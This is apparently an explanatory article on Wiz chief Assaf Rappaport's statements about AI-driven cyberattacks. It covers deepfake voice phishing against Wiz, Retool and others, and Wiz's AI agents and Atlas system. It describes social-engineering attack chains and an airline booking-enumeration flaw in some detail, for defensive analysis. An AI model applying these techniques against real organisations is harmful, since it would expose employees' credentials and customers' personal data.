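# Assaf Rappaport on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the use of AI by defenders

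## Who Rappaport is and what he said about AI up to mid-2024

Assaf Rappaport, born in Tel Aviv in 1983, is the Israeli co-founder and chief executive of Wiz, a security company whose software looks for weaknesses in the systems that other organisations run in the cloud, on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google bought Wiz for $32 billion in a deal that closed in March 2026. In recent years Rappaport has argued that artificial intelligence makes cyberattacks faster and easier to scale, and that defenders need the same technology to keep up. On the public record, he had not yet made that argument in 2023 and the first half of 2024. He said very little about AI in that period, and what he did say concerned customers who left their own AI data open to strangers.

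Rappaport learned cybersecurity in the Israeli military. *The Wizard of Wiz* (Konrad, 2023), a Forbes cover profile, describes his time in Talpiot, a programme that trains a few cadets across every branch of the armed forces while they study at university, and then in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence corps. Rappaport calls Unit 8200 the "Israeli NSA" in *Cloud Captains*, a March 2024 profile published by Index Ventures, a Wiz investor. After serving in Unit 81, which is smaller and more secretive, he spent two years at the consultancy McKinsey.

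In 2012 he founded Adallom with Ami Luttwak and Roy Reznik, two friends from 8200. The company protected files that businesses kept in online services, at first only Microsoft's SharePoint and later Box, Dropbox and Salesforce. Yinon Costica, a friend from Talpiot, joined in 2014. Microsoft bought Adallom in 2015 but did not publish a price; Konrad puts it at $320 million. Rappaport then led Microsoft's cloud security group and, according to his official Wiz biography, ran Microsoft's Israeli R&D centre as general manager.

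The four friends left Microsoft in early 2020 to start another company, Wiz. Their first idea was network security in the cloud, but they dropped it as too narrow after talking to dozens of corporate heads of security, who complained that their existing tools took too long to install and were too complicated to run. At Microsoft the founders had built only for Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. Rappaport wanted the new product to work across rival clouds, and described it to Index Ventures as the "Switzerland of cloud security". Wiz reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within 18 months.

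### What Wiz sells

Wiz's product checks a company's cloud servers for weaknesses without installing software on them. The customer grants it access to the cloud account, and within minutes it lists the machines, databases, user accounts and settings it finds there. The older method was to install a scanning program on each server, which required permission from the team that ran it and slowed the server down. It also worked only on servers the company knew it had, and large companies often don't know about all of theirs, as the Wiz researcher Scott Piper pointed out to Index Ventures.

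It then joins them up into what Wiz calls a security graph, a map in which every machine, permission and store of data is a point, and each line between two points is a relation such as "can connect to" or "may read". The map is useful because a large organisation always has more flaws than its staff can fix, and a plain list gives little help in choosing where to begin.

Take an invented retailer with 200 servers, all running the same outdated program, which has a known vulnerability (a flaw an attacker can use). A list sorted by the severity of the flaw shows 200 identical alarms. On the graph, the software can start from the open internet and follow the lines inward:

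1. Of the 200 servers, 188 accept connections only from inside the company, so an outsider cannot reach them directly.
2. Twelve face the internet. Eleven of those hold no permissions worth stealing.
3. The twelfth is a test machine that somebody forgot to switch off. Its credentials (the keys that prove to other systems who is asking) allow it to read every storage folder in the account, and one folder holds the customer records.

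An attacker who finds the twelfth server can use the flaw to take it over, pick up its credentials and copy the records. Security people call this mix of internet exposure, a flaw and broad permissions a toxic combination. Each part looks tolerable alone: plenty of servers face the internet on purpose, a flaw on an unreachable machine can usually wait, and broad permissions do no damage until the wrong person holds them. The map also helps identify the easiest repair. Breaking any one link stops this particular attack, and narrowing one machine's permissions may take minutes, while updating 200 servers takes weeks. Luttwak explained the approach to Konrad by comparing it to an office building with thousands of windows, where Wiz checks them all and prioritizes the unlocked ones nearest the ground or a fire escape.

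A graph of this kind cannot mark a flaw that nobody has reported yet, but it still shows which machines are exposed and what they can reach. Once the flaw becomes public, the graph helps to find every copy of the affected software. The investment firm Bridgewater used Wiz this way after a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists) came to light in 2021 in Log4j, a widely reused piece of code. Bridgewater's technology chief, Igor Tsyganskiy, told Konrad that Wiz paid for itself in one week by locating the firm's exposures.

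Wiz has since extended the graph to cover a customer's source code and running programs as well as its cloud settings. On its current home page, *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*, Wiz promises security teams that they will "operate at AI speed".

Rappaport sells defences against the threats he describes, and he later invested in other companies that do the same. Konrad put Rappaport's stake in Wiz at 10% in 2023. This doesn't make him wrong about the threats, and his position lets him see a great many real cloud systems. But his claim that attacks are getting worse is also a sales argument, so it needs support from people and incidents that don't depend on him.

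### What generative AI gives an attacker

Generative AI produces text, code, sound or images on request. It can help attackers in three main ways, two aimed at people and one at software.

Phishing is the oldest trick of the three. The attacker sends a message that fools the reader into giving up a password, money or access. Mass phishing used to be easy to spot because the messages were clumsy and everyone got the same wording. A good message, one that named the reader's supplier and last invoice, took a person time to research and write. A language model saves most of that time. It can turn public facts about a target into a fluent message in any major language, write a different one for each of ten thousand recipients, and draft replies to anyone who writes back.

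Impersonation goes further, because the victim believes they recognise a particular person. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of someone to speak any text the attacker supplies in that person's voice. The result is one kind of deepfake; others imitate a face on video. Executives are convenient to imitate because their conference talks and interviews are online and employees are used to doing what they ask. Attackers tried this on Wiz's staff in 2024.

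The remaining use is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An AI model can search code for flaws, and it can write an exploit, or code that takes advantage of a flaw, from a published description. The second ability may matter more day to day, because defenders have long relied on a delay between the publication of a flaw and the appearance of an exploit. According to the introduction to Software Engineering Daily's *Security in the Age of Instant Exploits* (2026), a podcast episode with Wiz's head of AI and threat research, Alon Schindel, that delay was often months in the past and is almost nothing now. The introduction also says that models can search the whole internet for exposed passwords and keys at a scale beyond any human team.

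Wiz's graph helps more against some of these uses than others. It cannot keep an employee from typing a password into a fake page or obeying a fake voice, but customers can use it to see what a thief could reach with the stolen password and limit the damage in advance. It is much more directly useful against faster exploitation, because the customer then needs to find the dangerous copies of a flawed program before someone else does.

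In all three cases the attacker uses AI as a tool, but AI systems can also be the target. A company that builds or adapts a model has to keep the model itself, the accounts that run it, and training data, which is often very large and often includes private material. A thief can steal all of these by ordinary means. A phrase like "AI security" can easily obscure the difference between AI as a tool and AI as a target, and Rappaport's early remarks make sense only with that difference in mind.

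### His remarks from 2023 to July 2024

Only one specific statement about AI and security on record from these eighteen months appears to be Rappaport's own, and it concerns AI as something customers must protect. None of his reported remarks from the period describes AI as a weapon for attackers.

The statement comes from Konrad's Forbes profile of Rappaport in the August/September 2023 issue, whose cover called him "AI's new top cop". Rappaport told Konrad that Wiz had recently found 33 terabytes of training data that one customer had left open to the world. An attacker would not have needed AI to take the data, and Konrad does not report that anyone stole it. The profile also says that "malicious hackers have AI tools of their own", but Konrad does not attribute this line to Rappaport, so it would be a mistake to quote it as an early warning from him.

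Konrad also reports that Wiz was building its own AI tools to answer questions about a customer's cloud and guide staff through incident response. So by mid-2023 the company was working on AI for defenders, meant to make people's work easier. Konrad doesn't make clear whether Rappaport told him this.

A similar leak soon became Wiz's standard example. Its researchers found 38 terabytes of Microsoft data that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed by accident. An intruder could potentially have read and altered employees' passwords, messages and backups, as Index Ventures describes it, or planted malicious code for other users to download. (Konrad doesn't name the customer in Rappaport's story, and the figures differ, so the two may or may not be the same case.)

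Wiz launched its first AI security product on 16 November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023), and cited the Microsoft leak at the launch. To protect customers' AI, the product listed the AI services in use across a company, including "shadow AI" that staff had brought in without telling the security department, and checked them for unsafe settings. It also looked for sensitive data in AI systems and extended the graph's search for attack paths to them, so in the retailer's case the path might end at training data instead of customer records. Wiz said in the launch announcement that over 62% of organisations were using at least one AI cloud service. Rappaport is not quoted. Costica, the executive who spoke for the product, compared AI to the cloud several years before, when nearly everyone used it but very few had a process to govern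 it.

The company kept to this theme over the winter. In January, SiliconANGLE (2024) covered a Wiz study of AI in the cloud and described the danger as new AI services going into use without established standards or governance. Index Ventures wrote in March that Rappaport saw opportunity in customers' rush to adopt AI, because they would need products like Wiz to stay secure. This at least reports his own outlook, though in an investor's paraphrase, and it is consistent with the remark about the 33 terabytes.

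When Rappaport talked about attackers, he explained their activity without referring to AI. In a profile that Amazon published in 2023, he urged founders not to cut security budgets in a recession because downturns are "fertile ground for new attack vectors". Amazon, not Rappaport, brought up generative AI in that profile, in reference to the extra demand the technology would bring to Wiz.

His other interviews were mostly about the company. Shalom Tel Aviv's *Wiz*, a publicity page on his 2023 appearances with CNBC, CNN and the German newspaper Tagesspiegel, lists their themes as Wiz's growth, the cloud security market and work with the US federal government. The written summary of Index Ventures' *Candid with Index*, a video interview from August 2023, covers the founders' history, hiring and lessons for entrepreneurs. These summaries suggest that he wasn't pressing a message about AI,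 though they are short and could easily have omitted a passing remark.

His own writing is stronger evidence, because there he chose the subject. When Wiz raised $1 billion in May 2024, Rappaport wrote a post titled *Celebrating Our $1 Billion Funding Round and $12 Billion Valuation*. "Cybersecurity moves at warp speed, and so must we," he wrote, and he called "Evolve or die" the motto of the modern age. The post doesn't mention AI, though readers who know his later speeches may read it into those lines. He was referring to consolidation, in which customers would replace many separate security products with a few broad platforms, and he intended Wiz to be one of them. His statement in Wiz's press release doesn't mention AI either, but one of the investors, Philip Clark of Thrive Capital, brought up "the challenge posed by AI". The next day Garfinkle (2024), in *Here's where Wiz CEO Assaf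 Rappaport is looking for deals*, quoted him on acquisitions, a stock market listing and why security markets tend to have a single winner.

He gave much the same account on stage at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah on 15 July 2024. In *Wiz CEO says 'consolidation in the security market is truly a necessity'*, Mathews (2024) reports that he called the industry too fragmented and argued that customers are safer with one platform for their cloud than with many tools. In *The security company that Alphabet may buy for $23 billion*, Meyer (2024) adds Rappaport's recollection that nobody picked up the phone in Wiz's first months. Neither article reports him saying anything about AI. This is probably because the Wall Street Journal had reported the day before that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was in advanced talks to buy Wiz. Rappaport called this the "23 ton elephant" in the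 room and declined to discuss it. Fortune did not lack interest in AI, since Meyer's article quotes two other speakers on it from the same day, the heads of the broker Robinhood and the robot maker Agility Robotics.

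## The cloned-voice attack on Wiz employees in 2024

Rappaport's earliest recorded remark about attackers using AI appears to date from 28 October 2024, when he spoke at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. He said that attackers had cloned his voice and used it in a voice message asking dozens of Wiz employees for their login credentials. Shibu explains in *Hackers Targeted a $12 Billion Cybersecurity Company With a Deepfake*, an Entrepreneur article on the talk, that working credentials would have let the attackers into Wiz's internal systems, where they could have stolen data.

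The attack failed because employees thought the voice was off. "That's how they were able to say, 'That doesn't sound like Assaf,'" Rappaport said.

The attackers cloned Rappaport's voice from a recording of him speaking at a public conference, used the clone to produce their request, and sent it to dozens of people. These details don't suggest much skill or expense, although Adaptive Security's *Wiz Security Targeted in Deepfake Attack* (2024) calls the attack sophisticated. The attack fits Rappaport's later argument about scale, because once attackers have a clone, they can target another person with almost no extra effort or money.

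Neither article names the attackers, reports that Wiz traced them, or explains how the message told employees to hand over their credentials. Both rely on Rappaport's account. He had less to gain from this story than from most warnings about threats, though, because Wiz's cloud product doesn't detect fake voices.

### Why his staff recognised the fake

Rappaport gets anxious when he speaks in public, which his employees know, and he sounds different on stage from how he sounds in the office. A voice clone tends to reproduce the delivery in its sample as well as the voice, so the attackers' message sounded like Rappaport on stage, and they sent it to employees who were used to his normal speech. The attackers might have done better with a different recording.

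The lesson Rappaport drew is less clear. Adaptive Security writes that he stressed vigilance and training, and that he thought human intuition could catch oddities that automated systems miss. But it doesn't quote him on this, and it sells training against deepfakes, so the wording may be more the company's than his. Shibu reports only the explanation about Rappaport's manner of speaking.

That explanation is plausible, but recognising a colleague's manner is a weak defence. The attackers could easily have found a recording of Rappaport in conversation, such as the video interview Index Ventures published in August 2023. Current tools can make a very convincing clone from 12 seconds of audio, or even five, according to Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security firm Cygenta, who is quoted in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026).

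The defence also depends on who is listening. Someone who had joined Wiz the week before, and had only seen Rappaport on stage, would have had nothing to compare the message with. Sending the message to dozens of people also makes it more likely that at least one will be fooled. If, for illustration, 30 employees each had an independent 90% chance of spotting the fake, and anyone who missed it complied, the chance that all 30 would spot it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The attacker would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one set of credentials. Real employees aren't independent, because one can warn the rest, and a mass message makes an early warning more likely, but the first person to listen may answer before any warning arrives.

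At about the same time, other security chiefs were trying to get their staff to take cloning seriously. Assaf Keren, chief security officer of the software company Qualtrics, spent $20 on a deepfake video of the company's president to warn colleagues. It showed the president as an evil AI persona sent from the future. Keren said he could have made it for free and paid only because he was lazy, according to *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake* (Brice, 2024), a report from a Fortune conference that December.

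Keren also described an attacker who had trained AI on transcripts of a company's earnings calls, so that a phishing attack on its finance staff would better mimic how an executive speaks. Wiz employees had relied on Rappaport's manner of speaking to tell him from the clone. Earnings calls are also formal, so that attacker may have had the same problem as the people who cloned Rappaport's voice. An attacker with stolen emails or recordings of internal meetings would avoid this problem.

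### LastPass and Retool

LastPass, which makes a password manager, had faced a similar attack six months before Rappaport's talk. On 10 April 2024 one of its employees received calls, texts and at least one voicemail on WhatsApp from someone posing as the chief executive, Karim Toubba. According to the company's own account, *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee* (Kosak, 2024), the employee ignored them and told the security team because WhatsApp was not a normal channel for company business and the messages pressed for urgent action, a familiar sign of fraud.

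Toubba told IT Brew (2025) that the clone sounded only "faintly" like him and that the employee, who worked in sales, could tell. As at Wiz, the sample may have come from a public talk. The employee would have had reason to suspect even a much better clone, because WhatsApp was the wrong channel. Salespeople seem to be common targets. In Capital Brief's *Risks from AI deepfakes are growing, says cybersecurity CEO*, Jay Chaudhry, who runs the security company Zscaler, describes a call in his own cloned voice to one of his salespeople.

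Retool, whose customers use its software to build internal business tools, came off much worse in August 2023. In the account that Retool published afterwards, the cloned voice comes in only once ordinary phishing has already worked:

1. Several employees got text messages from someone claiming to work in IT. The texts mentioned a payroll problem that would affect their health insurance enrolment, and linked to an imitation of the company's login page. Retool had recently announced that it was moving its logins to a service called Okta, so the request was not out of place.
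2. Almost everyone ignored the texts. One employee logged in on the fake page, which also asked for a second proof of identity.
3. The attacker then phoned this employee in what Retool describes as the deepfaked voice of a real member of the IT team. The caller knew the office floor plan, the employee's coworkers and the company's internal processes. The employee grew more and more suspicious during the call, but still gave the caller a one-time code, the short-lived number that an app generates as proof of identity.
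4. That code let the attacker add a device of their own to the employee's Okta account and get into the employee's Google account. Google's code-generating app had been saving its codes there, so the attacker now had all of them.
5. The codes opened Retool's private network and its internal administration tools. The attacker used these to take over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry, by changing email addresses and resetting passwords.

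Retool cut off the attacker's access and restored the 27 accounts. It's hard to tell how much the cloned voice contributed. Retool doesn't explain how it determined that the voice was cloned, and a caller with that much inside knowledge might have been persuasive in any voice. Timing probably helped too, since the texts came so soon after the Okta announcement. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace similarly told Fortune (2025) that an attempt to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, failed because it "missed the right moment", not because it was poorly made.

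The employee's growing suspicion is the most useful detail for judging what happened at Wiz. Wiz's staff had a recorded message, which they could replay or mention to a colleague before acting. On a live call, the caller can answer each doubt as it comes up and the employee has to decide within seconds, so a feeling that something is wrong may not be enough to make them hang up.

### How common voice cloning is now

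Reports of deepfake calls to private companies were rare in April 2024, according to Kosak, but they no longer are. The research firm Gartner surveyed 297 heads of cybersecurity between March and May 2026, and 41% reported at least one incident in the previous 12 months that involved a deepfake on an audio call with an employee. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) gives the corresponding figures as 36% for video calls and 79% for email phishing and related fraud, so phishing is still about twice as widespread as either kind of deepfake call.

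The survey doesn't show a rise, despite that headline. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) put the shares a year earlier at 43% for audio and 37% for video, and differences this small could easily be due to chance in samples of about 300. The question also counts a company with one incident the same as a company with fifty, and companies can't report fakes they didn't notice. The number of attacks could therefore have grown a lot while these percentages stayed level. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) mentions recent reports of an increase in phone attacks with cloned voices, but doesn't quantify it.

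Phone calls, with or without a cloned voice, have become a serious way into company systems. Voice phishing accounted for 23% of cloud-related security incidents in Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, according to McWalters (2026) in the Google Cloud article *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*. Page cites a 2026 study by the telecoms company Verizon in which fake texts combined with voice calls, as in the Retool attack, had a success rate 40% higher than traditional email phishing.

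In November 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against three men over a scheme that took more than $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Markovic (2026) describes the allegations in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*. A caller would use AI to mimic the chief executive's voice or image and tell an employee to contact lawyers working on a confidential-sounding deal. Other members of the group played the lawyers and eventually asked for a wire transfer. A British financial technology company lost $11.6 million, and two American hospital systems together lost close to $7.8 million. One defendant kept a handwritten script for the lawyer calls, with lines meant to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues.

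### Checks that do not depend on the ear

Those lines were there because the scheme could fail as soon as an employee asked someone else. Asking someone else is the standard advice, and it predates the attack on Wiz. In 2020 an employee of a technology company received a fake voicemail in which the "chief executive" wanted help with an urgent deal. The Star's *Scammers now using deepfake audio to impersonate CEOs in fraud attempts* (2020) reports that Nisos, the security firm that investigated, advised people in this position to call back on a known number.

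Calling the executive back works because the attacker doesn't normally control the executive's phone. The employee has to get the number from the company directory, since the attacker can put any number in the message, and has to feel free to question the boss. At Wiz, one call to Rappaport would have exposed even a perfect clone. Kosak's recommendation to verify suspicious requests through approved internal channels follows the same reasoning.

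An employee who is already talking to a suspected impostor can ask something that only the real person would know. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages, supposedly from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a big acquisition and a nondisclosure agreement that needed signing at once. The fraud failed when the executive asked a question that only Vigna could answer, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. Asking such a question is quicker than calling back but less reliable, because an attacker who has researched the target or read stolen emails may know the answer.

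For credentials, which is what the attackers wanted from Wiz, a technical fix is better than either. Retool recommends hardware security keys, small devices that hold a secret and never reveal it. When an employee logs in, the website sends a random challenge and the key signs it, which proves that the key is present. The browser also tells the key which web address is asking, and the key responds only for the site where the employee registered it. A fake login page has a different address, so it gets nothing it can use, and the employee has no code to read out over the phone. Passkeys do the same job with a secret on a phone or laptop. (Neither Shibu nor Adaptive Security reports whether Wiz required keys of this kind in 2024. If it did, a stolen password alone would have been of little use.)

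Keys protect logins, not payments, so they would not have helped the companies that wired money to fake lawyers. Attackers can also try to bypass them. McWalters describes an attacker who calls a company's help desk using an executive's cloned voice and claims to need urgent access to a locked account. Many help desks judge their staff by how quickly they finish each call, which encourages them to skip identity checks. McWalters recommends dropping that measure for calls where staff need to verify the caller's identity.

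Gibson reports that Gartner advises companies to make verification the expected step for any consequential request, on any channel, instead of teaching employees to "spot the fake." By that standard, Wiz's employees should have checked with Rappaport even if the message had sounded exactly like him.

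## Defence at machine speed, from the Google deal to 2026

Since Google agreed to buy Wiz in March 2025, Rappaport has come to argue for defence at "machine speed", his and Google's phrase for security software that acts without waiting for a person at each step. An employee who doubts a voice message has time to call the boss, because the attacker gets nothing until somebody responds. An attack on software can proceed without a response from anyone, so it may not leave time for that kind of check.

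### What he has said since the deal

In his blog post about the Google deal, Rappaport said the aim was to let customers "adopt and use cloud and AI securely", as quoted in Fortune's *Wiz founder thought leaving Microsoft was the most horrible decision ever*. He was still treating AI as something to protect, as he had in 2023, and did not yet emphasise speed.

"Everything is moving at the speed of AI," his co-founder Ami Luttwak told Konrad that July in an interview for Upstarts Media. Wiz was then working out what kind of AI agent to offer its customers' engineers. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little or no human direction. Rappaport gave Fortune several interviews at about the same time, but its profile, *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble* (Lev-Ram, 2025), doesn't quote him on AI. It only paraphrases him and his co-founders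 as seeing AI as a chance to grow, because customers need defending against the new risks it brings and because Wiz can use it to build new products.

Rappaport used the phrase "at machine speed" in a press release from Google (2026) on 11 March 2026, the day the deal closed. He wrote at more length that day in Wiz's post *It's Official*, which the Israeli business site CTech attributes to him. He wrote that Wiz's mission had not changed, but "now, we must do this at the speed of AI".

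Rappaport's next long statement was a Wiz blog post, listed under his name, about the company's first six months as part of Google. The post has no date, but he places it "nearly 6 months" after the deal closed, so he probably wrote it in late August or early September 2026. He describes three AI agents meant to help security teams respond at machine speed, and reports that nearly 90% of Wiz customers use AI-powered security features. That figure is hard to interpret because he doesn't list the features, and a customer who occasionally asks a chatbot a question may count the same as one whose agents look for intruders all day.

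### His argument, step by step

These statements add up to an argument that AI speeds up software development while threats grow more sophisticated, that people cannot review everything at that pace, and that defenders therefore need AI that knows their own systems. Rappaport doesn't present the argument in this order, and he supports some parts much better than others.

He gives the most evidence about software that people build quickly with AI. He wrote in March that applications now go "from idea to production in minutes", giving examples of what can go wrong. Wiz researchers had found an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that leaked millions of API keys, the credentials that programs use. They had also worked with Lovable, a service that writes applications from a user's plain-language description, and found that one in five organisations was exposed to systemic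 risks. He doesn't compare these with software that people wrote by hand, so it isn't clear whether AI makes the average program less safe. His argument doesn't depend on that, because if companies produce several times as much software of the same quality, a security team of the same size has several times as many flaws to deal with.

Rappaport argues for AI-powered defence, but he says surprisingly little in these posts about attackers' use of AI. He only asserts that threats are becoming more sophisticated, and in the March post he doesn't attribute this to AI. The sentence in the press release about attackers using AI "to operate with greater speed and sophistication" is Google's. He comes closest to linking AI to attacks in the six-month post, where he describes a Wiz report on how AI adoption and autonomous agents "reshape the economics of cloud exploitation".

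His colleagues are more direct. Luttwak said in June 2026 that AI was affecting cybersecurity faster than he had expected, according to Globes' *Wiz cofounder* (2026). Wiz's *Defending at Machine-Speed* says the time a customer has before someone exploits a weakness has gone "from weeks to minutes". Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group. In a keynote reported in ITPro's *'The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes'* (2026), Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, said the time between break-in and handover had fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds. This is a good reason to respond to alarms promptly, but it doesn't measure how long the break-in took or how long the second group needs to do damage. An ordinary script could also make the handover that fast without AI.

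On human review, Rappaport writes only that building at this pace "requires a new approach to security", one that doesn't slow customers down. In *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series*, Wiz's research team makes explicit what he implies, that periodic manual testing will not keep up with attackers who scan continuously. Such a test, called a penetration test, is an authorised attack on a company's own systems to find weaknesses. It used to cost about $30,000 and take two weeks, according to *Why Lightspeed and Wiz's Assaf Rappaport bet $37 million* (Lazarus, 2026). If a company tests every six months and its programmers introduce a flaw at a random point in between, the flaw waits three months on average for the next test. The case for continuous testing is therefore strong, and would be even if no attacker used AI. Conventional scanners can also run every day, so the case for testing with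 AI depends on whether it finds flaws that they miss.

Rappaport returns most often to the need for AI that knows the customer's own systems. In the press release he pairs Google's AI with Wiz's "deep context and knowledge of cloud and code environments". The reasoning is that an attacker has to discover how a company's machines, permissions and data fit together, while the company can look it up, for example on Wiz's security graph. Google Cloud likewise says that defenders know where every asset is, how the applications behave and which team owns them. Google has built a product on this idea, AI Threat Defense, which combines Wiz with Google's Gemini models, a code-fixing agent called CodeMender and the incident responders of Mandiant, according to Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster*. Wiz sells this advantage, which is real as long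 as the company's picture of its own systems is accurate.

### One flaw and three agents

Wiz named its three agents after the teams in a security exercise, where red attacks and blue defends. Red looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, Green traces them to the source code and proposes a fix, and Blue investigates signs of intrusion. Wiz (2026) announced Red at the RSA security conference and released it in public preview on 22 April.

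Rappaport's favourite example is that Red "exposed an entire airline booking database in fifteen minutes". Wiz's *The Red Agent POV* describes how. Red started with only the address of the airline's website. It read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser, found the server that handles bookings, and opened a session as an anonymous visitor. The server then gave it a list of 942 operations, including one that looked up a booking by its number.

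The airline had numbered its bookings in sequence, and the server didn't check whether the person requesting a booking was allowed to see it. Red requested one and received a customer's complete record. It tried twenty numbers in a row, and each returned a different customer's record. The records covered two years and included names, dates of birth, billing addresses, partly hidden card numbers and itineraries. The same anonymous session had permission to change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds, though Wiz doesn't report that Red did any of this. "Exposed" here means that Red proved the database was open to anyone, though it read only a small sample.

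Wiz's account covers only Red's part. It doesn't name the airline or describe a repair, so the rest of this example illustrates how Green and Blue might handle the same flaw, assuming the airline is a Wiz customer and has connected its source code.

Green would start from the exposed server, find the code that looks up bookings and identify the team responsible for it. It would open a pull request, a proposed change that the programmers can accept or reject. The change could be as short as a rule that refuses a request unless the booking belongs to the person asking. But airport staff and travel agents open other people's bookings all day, and a careless version of that rule could halt check-in. Somebody who knows the business should read the proposal before it goes live, and that person may be asleep. Green would remove the time needed to diagnose the problem and write a fix, but the wait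 for approval would stay the same.

Blue would search the server's records for signs that anyone had found the flaw before Red. An anonymous visitor who opened twenty consecutive bookings would be an obvious suspect, and Blue could cut off that session or block the lookup until the repair was ready. A thief who spread the requests over several weeks would be much harder to catch. Wiz points out that every request in Red's attack was valid and went to a legitimate address, so a standard security tool would detect nothing unusual.

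In ITPro's report from the Google Cloud Next conference, Yinon Costica, Wiz's co-founder and head of product, described how the agents are supposed to work together. Red can call Green after it finds a weakness, and Blue can try to detect Red while it is working, which tests whether the customer would notice a real intruder. Costica said Green's task, working out what a finding means and how to respond, normally takes days or even weeks of manual work.

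The airline case is good evidence that an AI agent can quickly find what conventional scanners miss. Those scanners mostly look for known patterns, whereas Red had to work out what several harmless-looking facts meant together. Wiz writes that any attacker with access to a leading AI model could do the same today. The case is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of AI-powered attacks than anything Rappaport himself writes about them.

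The airline example is weaker support for his emphasis on context, because Red didn't require inside knowledge of the airline's systems and had none. That knowledge matters later, for finding the right code, the right team and any earlier intruder.

The airline could also have prevented this with precautions that need neither AI nor speed, such as checking permission on every request and using booking numbers that nobody can guess. By Wiz's account, missing permission checks have topped the standard industry list of risks for such systems since 2019. A sceptic of machine-speed defence could fairly say that the airline needed competent programming more than an autonomous defender. Wiz answers that most organisations don't take these precautions and that AI coding tools don't reliably add them. If that's right, such flaws will become more numerous and somebody will have to find them, though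 it would be easier to avoid creating them.

### How much to automate

Costica has set a more ambitious target than any Rappaport has stated publicly. "The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes we know," he said at the conference, and he called it "the only way to go". He wants companies to use AI against themselves as much as possible to find their weaknesses before attackers do. Rappaport writes about giving security teams "new superpowers" and helping them respond faster, which leaves the teams in place. He hasn't said in these posts which decisions a person should still make.

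The airline example suggests that the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Investigating a false alarm wastes some computing time, so that work is easy to hand to an agent. Google reports that its investigation agent, which is separate from Blue, handled more than five million alerts in 2025 and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. But an agent that wrongly blocks a booking system on a holiday weekend could do more damage than many intruders, so a company has good reason to keep a person in charge of that decision, even if that takes a few minutes longer.

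In September 2026 Wiz launched a programme that searches for weaknesses in public services, critical infrastructure and nonprofits, which often can't afford much security. Luttwak and Nagli (2026) report in *Scan for Good* that the programme combines AI with human researchers and that its early work led to the repair of hundreds of exposures. Wiz staff had to validate the findings and then work with the affected organisations to get them fixed. The search may well have run at machine speed, but reaching the right person at a small water utility, for example, was probably slower.

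### Atlas and the CyberGym score

In the six-month post Rappaport also promotes Project Atlas, a system of AI agents that searches source code for vulnerabilities. He reports that it scored 90.9% on the CyberGym benchmark and "outranks both Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak".

CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a known software flaw. The agent gets a written description of the flaw and the code that contains it, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best combination of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time. On the full set, that is roughly 300 flaws, and 90.9% would be about 1,370. This is impressive progress for little more than a year, and Atlas is one of the clearer signs of it.

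Attackers want the same ability, because it shortens the time between the publication of a flaw and the first exploit. They have to trigger a flaw before they can use it to take over a machine, though triggering it isn't enough by itself. A high CyberGym score is therefore evidence that defenders have a better tool, but it is at least as strong evidence that they have less time than they used to.

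The score shows much less about how well Atlas would defend a live company, for several reasons:

- Nobody hands a defender a description of a flaw that nobody has found yet. Wiz's *Atlas*, the company's technical account, is frank about this and calls reproduction an "arguably easier problem" than discovery. Rappaport leaves the caveat out.
- Every CyberGym task of this type contains a real flaw. A system could do very well on them and still bury a security team in false alarms when it scans healthy code.
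- Reproducing a flaw doesn't repair it. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, built a newer benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities because existing tests didn't cover the whole course from discovery to a working patch.
- Many break-ins don't begin with a flaw in a program's code. The people who cloned Rappaport's voice, for instance, were after passwords.

Using the score to rank systems is also a problem. Wiz calls CyberGym a critical tool for developing Atlas as well as for measuring it, and a system tends to do better on a test its makers used to tune it than on other tests. The software flaws in the test are also publicly known, so some models may have seen them in training. Neither point would explain a rise from 20% to 90.9%, but both make a lead of a few points over a competitor mean very little. More generally, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026)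 reports that tests are not keeping up with what AI can do. In June 2026 the testing lab Irregular released a benchmark for offensive tasks such as gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network, which are closer to what an intruder does inside a company.

Better evidence for Atlas comes from code whose flaws nobody had pointed out beforehand. Wiz reports that Atlas found more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities in heavily reviewed open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their cloud applications. Atlas first maps where outside data enters a program and what dangerous operations that data could reach. Several agents then look for weaknesses independently. For each candidate, one agent argues that the flaw is exploitable, another argues that it isn't, and a third decides. Atlas then builds a working copy of the software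 and tries to trigger the flaw, which should remove most false alarms.

Wiz is withholding the technical details until the maintainers have fixes, which is responsible but means outsiders can't judge how serious most of the 200 are. In one related discovery that is public, a Wiz researcher used an early version of the system to find a critical flaw in GitHub, where millions of programmers store their code. Wiz says GitHub paid its largest bounty ever for it. Customers could not yet buy Atlas when Wiz (2026) described it for the Black Hat security conference, and Rappaport writes that it "will help power" Wiz's code scanning.

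### Where he puts his own money

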